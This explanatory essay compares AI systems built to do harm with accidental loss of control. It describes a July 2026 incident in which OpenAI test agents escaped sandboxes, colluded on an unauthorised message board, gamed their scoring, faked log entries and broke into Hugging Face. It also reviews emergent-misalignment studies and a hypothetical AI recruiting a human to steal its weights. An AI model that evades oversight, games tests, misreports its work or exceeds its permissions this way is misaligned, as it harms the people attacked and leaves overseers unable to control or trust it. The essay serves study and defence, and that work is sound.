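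Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing access. In several incidents in 2026, they broke into companies' cloud accounts and used the AI services there, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Others buy stolen access from underground shops. But the bills attract attention. Help Net Security reports that in one case, attackers made millions of requests with stolen credentials before someone cancelled the credentials after about 24 hours. A system that relied on stolen accounts would have to keep finding new ones.

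The maker also needs somewhere to run the agent. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented chips doesn't need the model's provider, but the company that owns the chips can still shut it down. Using his own hardware avoids this, but limits the agent to the computing power he can afford, and the agent stops if someone seizes the machines. Copies on many hacked computers would be harder to remove, but few ordinary computers can run a highly capable model.

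#### Detection and physical work

Autonomous attacks are also fairly easy to notice at the moment. Google says today's tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. It expects attackers to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. Detection would slow a self-replicating system more than a single attack, because a thief may need access for only a few hours, while the system has to avoid notice for as long as it runs.

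The need for physical work mainly limits harm outside computers. An agent can delete a hospital's records without anyone's help, but to handle materials or build a device it would need robots or people willing to work for it. It could hire people without telling them what the work was for. But each extra person or company adds another step that has to succeed, and any of them might ask questions, make a mistake or refuse.

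## How deliberate harm differs from accidental loss of control

A self-sustaining harmful agent faces much the same obstacles whether someone built it to do harm or its developer lost control of it, but the ways of preventing the two often differ. Many safeguards depend on a developer who wants to apply them, and a malicious maker doesn't. Police can't prevent an accidental loss of control by uncovering a plot, because there isn't one. The best-documented accidental case so far took place at OpenAI in July 2026.

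### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. To measure their full ability, it left off some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models.

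*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

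The test asked each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program, but many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the expected answers using a shortcut, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, which most of the agents already had.

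OpenAI identifies four tendencies behind the attack: cheating to get a better score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in. A few refused, and some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

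Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records because there were too many to read by hand. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deceptive. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the explanation.

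### How much control has to be lost

Whether OpenAI lost control in July depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Some require a system more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. They also differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control means that people have no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily require that. A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate has a still broader definition, which includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

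OpenAI lost control by the bill's definition, but it stopped the agents and took back its systems, so the incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but for days it had not constrained them. The article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the incident a significant loss of control because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

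Stix and colleagues suggest grading loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its economic cost stays below the level at which the US government treats an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Based on the damage reported so far, the July incident was probably a deviation.

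The grading is rough because Stix and colleagues used economic impact to stand for both severity and persistence when they plotted twelve scenarios from earlier literature. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a costly event that ends quickly from a costly one that nobody can stop. They also leave out malicious makers. They name misalignment and other malfunctions as the triggers for loss of control, but a system built to do harm may have neither.

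### The two risks side by side

| | Malicious maker | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | A person | Training, or a badly designed task |
| Where it can start | Anywhere someone can run a capable model | With the newest models, at a few developers; later, wherever people run agents |
| Timing | Usually months behind the frontier | Possibly before a model's release |
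| Resources | Usually small | Up to those of a large AI company |
| Harm | Sought | A by-product |
| Threats of punishment | Deter some makers | Can influence the developer |
| Warning signs | Purchases, recruitment, threats | Logs and smaller incidents at the developer |
| Who can shut it down | The maker, his hosting company or the police | The developer, while it controls the computers |

The entries for malicious makers describe a small group or one person. But a state or a senior employee of an AI company could have a frontier model and a lot of computing power, so the differences in timing and resources might disappear.

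#### Where the aim comes from

OpenAI's agents had the harmless aim of passing a test, but training had left them with harmful ways of pursuing it. In response, OpenAI is rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop, and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Such training should make accidents less likely, but it does not stop a maker who wants to cause harm, because he can fine-tune the model again. He may even welcome agents that ignore outsiders. A colleague could stop a malicious maker by reporting his violent plans, but this would not have helped at OpenAI, where there was no such person to report.

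A safeguard against malicious people may even cause an accident. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although the agent never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read, but is not sure.

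#### Where it can start

Only a few companies build frontier models, so independent inspectors could work inside all of them, which would help against accidents with the newest systems. Inspectors could not visit everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and they wouldn't know whom to visit first. Protection against small makers therefore has to come from other measures, such as limiting what developers release or protecting possible victims.

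Even with a single developer, an accident has many chances to start, because one developer can run many agents. If each agent independently had a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of setting up an unauthorised message board, a test with 20,000 agents would have an 86% chance of producing at least one board. One board was enough in July, because the other agents only had to find it.

Accidents are also no longer limited to one company. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems in Australia and the United States during the year. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying *Fortune*'s reporting, reports more than 100 incidents. The two figures are compatible, since one incident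 can affect several systems.

#### Which comes first

An internal model carried out most of the July attack, so an accident happened before any outsider could have used that model to do the same thing on purpose. Small makers usually have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which has recently taken about four months on general tests. The wait is longer if counted from the start of a developer's private testing. For example, if a company tested a model for three months before release, an equally good open model would appear seven months after testing began.

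Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses before malicious makers can exploit them, but it doesn't help with the first accident, which may be how defenders learn about the weaknesses. Similarly, refusing to release a model keeps it from small makers, unless someone steals it, but would not have prevented the July incident.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. In its technical report, it predicts that attackers will deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, and says companies should treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat. OpenAI made this forecast while explaining its own failure, but the agent-run campaigns that Anthropic and Google have reported make it believable.

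#### What the system has to work with

The July agents used a large company's computers at its expense. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident, and some agents ran for days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that even analysing the records afterwards cost about $400,000 in model use.

A small maker might still afford a large number of agents. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 700 attempts would cost about $32,000. Agents that ran as long as OpenAI's would cost much more. The bigger difference may be in ability. The July agents found previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a weaker model might not find them however many copies the maker ran.

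Stix and colleagues recommend reducing accidents by giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs for its task. A developer can also cap its reasoning budget. These limits don't stop a malicious maker, who sets his own system's permissions. Checking who rents large numbers of chips might catch him, but it would not restrain a company running tests in its own data centres.

#### Whether anyone wants the harm

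The damage at Hugging Face was a by-product, so OpenAI could have eliminated much of the reason for the attack by removing the impossible tasks. A malicious maker's system has no comparable fix, because its maker will look for another way to cause harm if the first one fails.

The agents also did much less damage than their access allowed. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article relaying NBC News, says they reached five customer datasets but did not affect the site's models or applications. Someone who wanted to hurt the site's users could have done far more harm with the same access.

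Accidental harm can be as great as deliberate harm, or greater. A criminal who needs his victims to pay has a reason to stop before he ruins them, but an AI agent pursuing a score has no such reason unless its developer has trained one into it.

#### Whether threats work

The threat of prison may deter a malicious maker who wants money or political support, but probably not one who plans to die in the attack. When a developer loses control of an AI system by accident, a court can penalise the developer, which gives it a reason to be careful. California has brought a civil suit against OpenAI over the July incident. According to SGGP, the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims yet.

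Developers can also change what a system gains from breaking the rules. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the July test's scoring. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted failure or OpenAI caught it cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the attack.

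Suppose that an agent scores 1 if it cheats undetected, 0 if it admits failure, and $-F$ if the scorer catches it. If the scorer catches cheating with probability $q$, the average score from cheating is

$$(1-q) - qF$$

With no penalty ($F=0$), cheating does better than honesty on average unless the scorer catches every case. If it catches one case in five, honesty does better only when $F$ is greater than 4. Test scores do not themselves change a model, so Knox's explanation works only if the agents had carried over habits from training with similar scoring. That seems likely, since OpenAI found that cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating.

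#### What people could notice beforehand

OpenAI had about ten weeks of warnings. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of test, but they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage and some repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, the day after another alert.

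The company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this estimate may benefit from hindsight. Such monitoring can also become less effective if agents alter their records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the ones they noticed were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people.

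A malicious maker has the same kinds of logs but doesn't want to show them to anyone. Other people might notice signs such as unusual purchases, attempts to recruit help, and threats, though AI companies are poorly placed to notice these if he uses a downloaded model. Police can watch for such signs, but an accident that begins inside a routine test gives them few to find.

#### Who can stop it

OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, twelve days after the agents rebuilt their message board. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. It could do so because it controlled the computers that ran the model. An emergency shutdown plan is therefore useful against accidents, provided somebody notices in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

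A malicious maker can shut down his AI too, but he doesn't want to, so someone else has to find his machines or persuade a hosting company to cut him off. Defences at the victim's end work whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. For example, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them.

### Is AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind?

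Yampolskiy attached a strong claim to his matrix of pathways to dangerous AI. He argued that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs it deliberately can include every other type of fault. The argument compares what is possible. Let $H(c,d)$ be the harm that a system with capability $c$ and design $d$ would do, and let $d_{\text{acc}}$ be any design that could arise by accident. A malicious maker who could choose freely among all designs could choose that one or something worse, so

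$$\max_{d} H(c,d) \ge H(c,d_{\text{acc}})$$

The inequality must hold at equal capability, but that doesn't show that anyone will find or want the worst design. A maker who wants money would avoid a fault that made his system ignore him. Only someone with an unlimited aim would welcome every fault on Yampolskiy's list. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes the weaker claim that purposeful design is "just as likely" to include the other types of safety problem.

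The July incident provides some support for the claim. In later tests on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT could make its model's attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A malicious maker would leave out such protection and try to train away the reluctance that led some of the agents to refuse. He could also direct the agents towards damage, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days on a mistaken idea about a scorer and sometimes got in one another's way.

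Yampolskiy also had a good answer to critics who said dangerous behaviour was a side effect of particular designs and might never appear. Their objection does not apply when somebody deliberately builds an AI to be dangerous. His answer matters less now than in 2015, because dangerous behaviour has also appeared by accident.

The inequality applies only when the capabilities are equal, and often they are not. If a small maker's system has capability $c_m$ and a frontier developer's has a higher capability $c_f$, the worst design at $c_m$ may do less harm than an accidental fault at $c_f$. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, but a weak agent that always tries to cause damage might fail to get in.

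A capable misaligned system can act as an adversary even with no malicious person behind it. In July the agents got around controls, shared their discoveries and experimented with falsifying their own records. Lin and colleagues compare safety with a checksum, which catches random errors but not an enemy who recalculates it. That comparison doesn't fit accidents like July's, because it assumes that accidental faults don't try to defeat the check. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that a safety mechanism doesn't count as working unless it can withstand malevolent people. After July, that looks like a sensible standard for containing accidents too.

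Yampolskiy's claim is thus strong as a comparison between two equally capable systems. Ranking the risks people face also requires estimating how likely each kind is, which he does not do in this argument, so it gives only weak support for a ranking.

### Causes further back

Dividing harm into accidents and misuse can mislead. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, where an engineer built a faulty system or a person misused a working one. They wanted people to look also at structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that shape what engineers and users do. One example was an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her, but engineers had disabled its emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe linked that decision to the engineers' fear that an oversensitive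 system would compare badly with competitors' cars.

A structural account of the July incident would begin with conditions in the industry, well before the agents found the message board. Financiarul describes an industry in which security checks compete with release dates, and companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once, supervised largely by other AI models. Those conditions make it easier to understand why OpenAI's tests contained impossible tasks and ran without the monitoring software. Saying that competition caused the attack would overstate its role, since OpenAI also had specific warnings that its staff could have acted on.

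Competition between AI companies can also help malicious makers. When a company releases a powerful open-weight model to win users from its rivals, it gives every small malicious maker a better starting point. If one of them is caught, the others can still use the model. Competition can therefore increase the risk of both deliberate harm and accidental loss of control, and researchers who study the two separately may miss this.

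*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead treats structural causes as separate pathways, listing unsafe organisations and competitive deployment alongside misaligned systems and harmful human use. It says these pathways can interact but have different causes and may need different safeguards. This is more practical for someone choosing a safeguard, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach better explains why someone failed to use one. A structural explanation can also be too broad to act on. Competition among companies had existed for years before July, and knowing about it did not help OpenAI's on-call staff decide which test to stop.

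### How researchers and officials weigh the two

Official documents mostly list both risks without ranking them. In their international report, Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and loss of control as separate risks and note that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues write that California's frontier AI law counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents developers must report, and that the European code requires developers to assess it.

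Safety tests have concentrated on what a model could add to deliberate attacks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that companies' evaluations and government institutes mainly deal with biological, chemical and computer attacks. His study defines a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He expects such an incident to involve an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. The study deliberately examined a single dramatic scenario, so it is not evidence that terrorism is more likely than an accident of the same size.

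Company leaders have talked more about accidents since July. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over large parts of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI, and that one company, country or individual could use it to impose its will on everyone else. His second warning was about someone already powerful, so neither was mainly about small malicious makers.

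The people who know the July incident best disagree about what it implies. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. His company distributes open models, which he defends as part of the answer to AI's risks. Someone could share his estimate and still worry seriously about attacks that kill 50 people or cost a billion dollars, because neither would come close to ending humanity.

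## Cases that are both deliberate and accidental

A maker can set out to do some harm and end up doing much more. This may have happened with NotPetya, malware that the British and American governments later attributed to the Russian military. In June 2017 it entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, then spread by itself to firms around the world, including some in Russia. Nobody outside the operation knows whether its makers expected that. An AI system could also spread further than its makers want, and it could pick up aims they never meant to give it.

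### A maker who gets more than he trained for

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on a narrow task spreads to unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the model's new behaviours.

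The researchers also trained two control groups of models. They trained one on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same flawed code but with users who had asked for flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the apparent intent mattered, because an assistant seems malicious when it secretly gives a user flawed code but not when it helps a teacher.

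To measure the effect, they had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the team picked the eight afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

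Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models and scored more than a million answers. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but among the open-weight models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, did so consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that four large models became less aligned after training on insecure code. Smaller models seem more vulnerable to bad advice than to bad code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

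#### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after such training. They found a pattern, which they called a toxic persona, that was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

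Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in a model before any harmful training. The 14-billion-weight model read the same text once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The difference in its internal activity gave Nadaf a set of directions to test. Suppressing activity along these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that activity along these directions is a cause of misaligned answers, but only for one model. In that model, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the educational version did, so the contrast between Betley's groups does not hold everywhere.

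Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad change. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the broad change came late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the model's newly learnt skill at writing insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested various schedules for training models on risky financial advice. None clearly reduced misalignment while teaching the lesson equally well. The difference in training data may explain the conflicting results, since Schreiber and Goldstein also found the narrow lesson and the broad change harder to separate when they trained models on medical material.

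#### How easily it reverses

Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps its malicious answers had almost disappeared. A later paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), makes this recovery look less reassuring. In that study, a model recovered after about 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad training could misalign a recovered model again.

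Training on good examples may also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a format that resembled the code in its training. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better. The rate in the code-like format was then 0.41%, which was still several times the rate on the standard questions.

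#### What this means for a real maker

A criminal might fine-tune an open-weight model to defraud strangers. If the model generalises from this training to harm he didn't intend, it might also deceive him, or do damage that leaves his victims unable to pay. A low rate of such behaviour could matter in an agent that makes many decisions. If each of 50 decisions independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of going against his wishes, the chance of at least one such decision would be 39%.

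The experiments measured only what models wrote in answer to questions, so they don't show that an agent would turn on its maker or resist a shutdown, which would also take considerable ability. In Betley's training data, the model works against its own user, whereas a criminal's examples would mostly show a model doing what its user asks. Wang and colleagues tested models that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. These had some specific faults, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but were not broadly misaligned until the researchers trained them on bad advice. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't necessarily cause emergent misalignment, though it doesn't protect against it either.

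A maker who noticed the problem would have trouble fixing it. Nadaf's method also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it would not give him a model that was harmful in only one way. Later training on good examples might fail on the tasks he cares about most, since those resemble his harmful training data. Stopping the training early might work if he tested the system carefully enough to know when to stop. A state laboratory would probably test that carefully, but somebody working alone and in a hurry might not.

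### A misaligned system with a human accomplice

Harm can also begin with a system whose developer intended none, and become deliberate when a person joins in. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, a case that spans more than one of their risk areas. Both the system and the helper are acting against the developer's intent.

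An AI system and an employee working together could make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft requires breaking into a server and then getting past staff in a building. The system has a 50% chance of breaking into the server and a 1% chance of getting past the staff, while the employee's chances are 2% and 40%. Alone, the system would succeed 0.5% of the time and the employee 0.8%. If each did the part they were better at, they would succeed 20% of the time. A company that tested its models and vetted its staff separately could judge both risks to be small and miss the risk of the two working together.

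A person could also give the AI system a bank account, an identity document or somewhere to keep its computers, either for money or because he believes that AI should replace humanity. If he then installed the stolen weights and ran the system to cause harm, he would be a malicious maker too, even though the plan was not his. His aims need not match the system's. For example, he might expect a share of stolen money, but find that the system no longer needed his help once it could pay for its own computers.

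There is little evidence that a system could find such a person. In a test described in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model got a freelance worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. But the evaluators had set up the task, and the worker was deceived rather than willing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents recruited one another, not people. A system looking for a criminal accomplice would take a bigger risk, since anyone it approached could report it.

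Shah and colleagues' countermeasures for misuse and for misalignment would both help here. Limits on what an agent may send to outsiders would make it harder for the agent to recruit anyone, and a rule that no employee can copy weights on their own would limit what a recruit could do. These measures work even if nobody knows whether the person or the system would approach the other first.

### When success at alignment helps the malicious

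Better alignment should make accidental loss of control less likely, but it could also give malicious people systems that carry out their plans more reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for future systems that outperform people at all intellectual work. They begin with what they call the alignment dilemma. Their case that misaligned AGI would probably disempower humanity has three premises:

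1. Its goals differ from those its designers intended.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to seek them.
3. It is capable enough to take them from people.

Their case that aligned AGI could also lead to catastrophe has three premises of its own:

1. It pursues the goals of the people it answers to.
2. Some of those people may want to dominate or harm others, and the system would be powerful enough to let them.
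3. Without alignment they could not steer it well enough to carry out such a plan.

Simon Friederich had made the simpler argument in 2023 that completely aligned AGI "by definition, tries to do what its operators want", so a group with a monopoly on it might have far more power than any present technology gives. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also credit Yum (2024) with arguing that aligned AGI carries severe risks of misuse. They add the question of whether the danger follows from the meaning of alignment or depends on how people achieve it.

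#### Objections to the dilemma

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the claim that a misaligned system would seek extreme power. He argues that moderate power may serve most goals about as well, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people. They add that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", could use any amount of resources, whereas a goal like "have fun tonight" needs few.

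Other critics doubt that AGI would pursue any goal consistently, since training might leave it with a collection of competing habits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training would probably produce planning because it is so useful, and that habits can include seeking power. They concede that a system with limited goals or without long-term plans might be misaligned but comparatively safe. In both replies they rely more on theory than on experiment, and they claim only that the risk is credible.

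The objection to Friederich's argument is that alignment has to be alignment with somebody. If a system serves the goals of a group $A$, people outside $A$ have no protection. But if $A$ includes everyone whose interests matter morally, being aligned no longer means being willing to harm others for an operator. The danger therefore does not follow from the definition of alignment, though nobody has explained how a system would serve everyone in practice when their goals conflict.

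Alignment can also be partial or fixed at one point in time. A system might follow the goals its operators had when they trained it but ignore later changes. It would be a poor tool for a conspirator who had to revise his plan, but its developers would also find it hard to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system dynamically aligned if it keeps up with changes in its operators' goals, and they think such a system would be easier to misuse.

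#### Why the technique matters

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then discuss three methods that developers use now. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In the second, called constitutional AI, a model rates the answers according to written principles. The third, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest. All three can also serve harmful aims. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

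Other techniques may help malicious people less. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, without specifying what that behaviour should be. AI control is meant to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that both could ease the tradeoff. But robustness might still help a malicious maker by making their system harder for defenders to trick.

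They conclude that how much alignment increases the risk of misuse depends on the technique and on who can use it, so the tradeoff is not inevitable. They think several current alignment methods plausibly do increase that risk, but they do not recommend giving up on alignment, which may still prevent more harm than it enables. They also suggest measures that could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, such as easing the race between developers and requiring outside assessments before release.

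#### Can good values solve the problem?

Developers can align a system with values that include refusing to do harm. This protects against malicious users of a hosted model, as long as the refusals hold. It protects much less against people who fine-tune an open-weight model, since they can train the refusals away. It doesn't protect against malicious makers who train the system themselves, because they decide whose goals it serves, and better alignment methods let them give it their own goals more reliably.

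A stronger version of the reply is that a very capable system could resist attempts to change its values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would often succeed. But many safety researchers want systems that people can correct, and a system that resisted only malicious makers would need to distinguish them from developers fixing a mistake correctly every time. Resistance also wouldn't help if the maker trained his system from scratch, because it would never have had good values to defend.

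Research on emergent misalignment offers a small present-day example of the tradeoff. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping so that companies can fine-tune models without making them broadly misaligned. A malicious maker could use the same advice to build a system that harms only the people he chooses, though honest developers would benefit more overall because there are far more of them.

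### Telling malice from accident

After a serious incident, investigators may have to decide whether somebody released a harmful system on purpose. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, criminals or a foreign state could have been responsible, and even OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had done it. In mixed cases, investigators have to ask whether anyone wanted harm, how much they wanted, and whether the system went further than they intended. Each question calls for different kinds of evidence.

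| Evidence | Suggests intent | Suggests accident |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given to the system | They name the damage as a goal | They describe a legitimate task |
| Training data | Someone selected examples of the harmful behaviour | The data served an ordinary purpose |
| Preparation | False names, hidden payments, stolen accounts | Normal accounts and recorded approvals |
| Choice of victims | They match somebody's motive | They were merely in the way of a task |
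| Operator's reaction | Moves the system to new machines | Tries to stop it and reports it |

If the instructions named a limited target but the operator later tried frantically to shut the system down, he was probably a maker who lost control of it. No single piece of evidence is conclusive. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, so harmful behaviour does not prove that anyone chose harmful data. Even a maker who did choose it may not have wanted everything the system went on to do.

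Having the model itself could help investigators decide which training data to examine first. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the change each training example would make to a model's weights with the change the model's later harmful answers would make. In randomly chosen pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was more similar to the harmful answers by this measure 86.5% of the time in a fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. This is too weak to convict anybody, and even a perfect method would show only which examples caused the behaviour, not why someone chose them.

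Investigators would also need to recreate the conditions in which the system did harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. An investigator who asked only general questions could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless and that a person must have directed the attack.

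The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up in deliberate cases than in accidental ones. If $D$ means a deliberate release, $A$ an accident and $E$ the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid A)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that an incident was deliberate, then find training data selected for harm. If they would find such data in 80% of deliberate cases and 10% of accidents (all invented figures), the chance that the incident was deliberate rises to 67%. It rises less if somebody could have planted the data. A malicious maker may mislead investigators by claiming to have made a mistake, and a careless company may do so by blaming outsiders. The NotPetya malware displayed a ransom demand as if criminals had made it, but paying could not restore the files.

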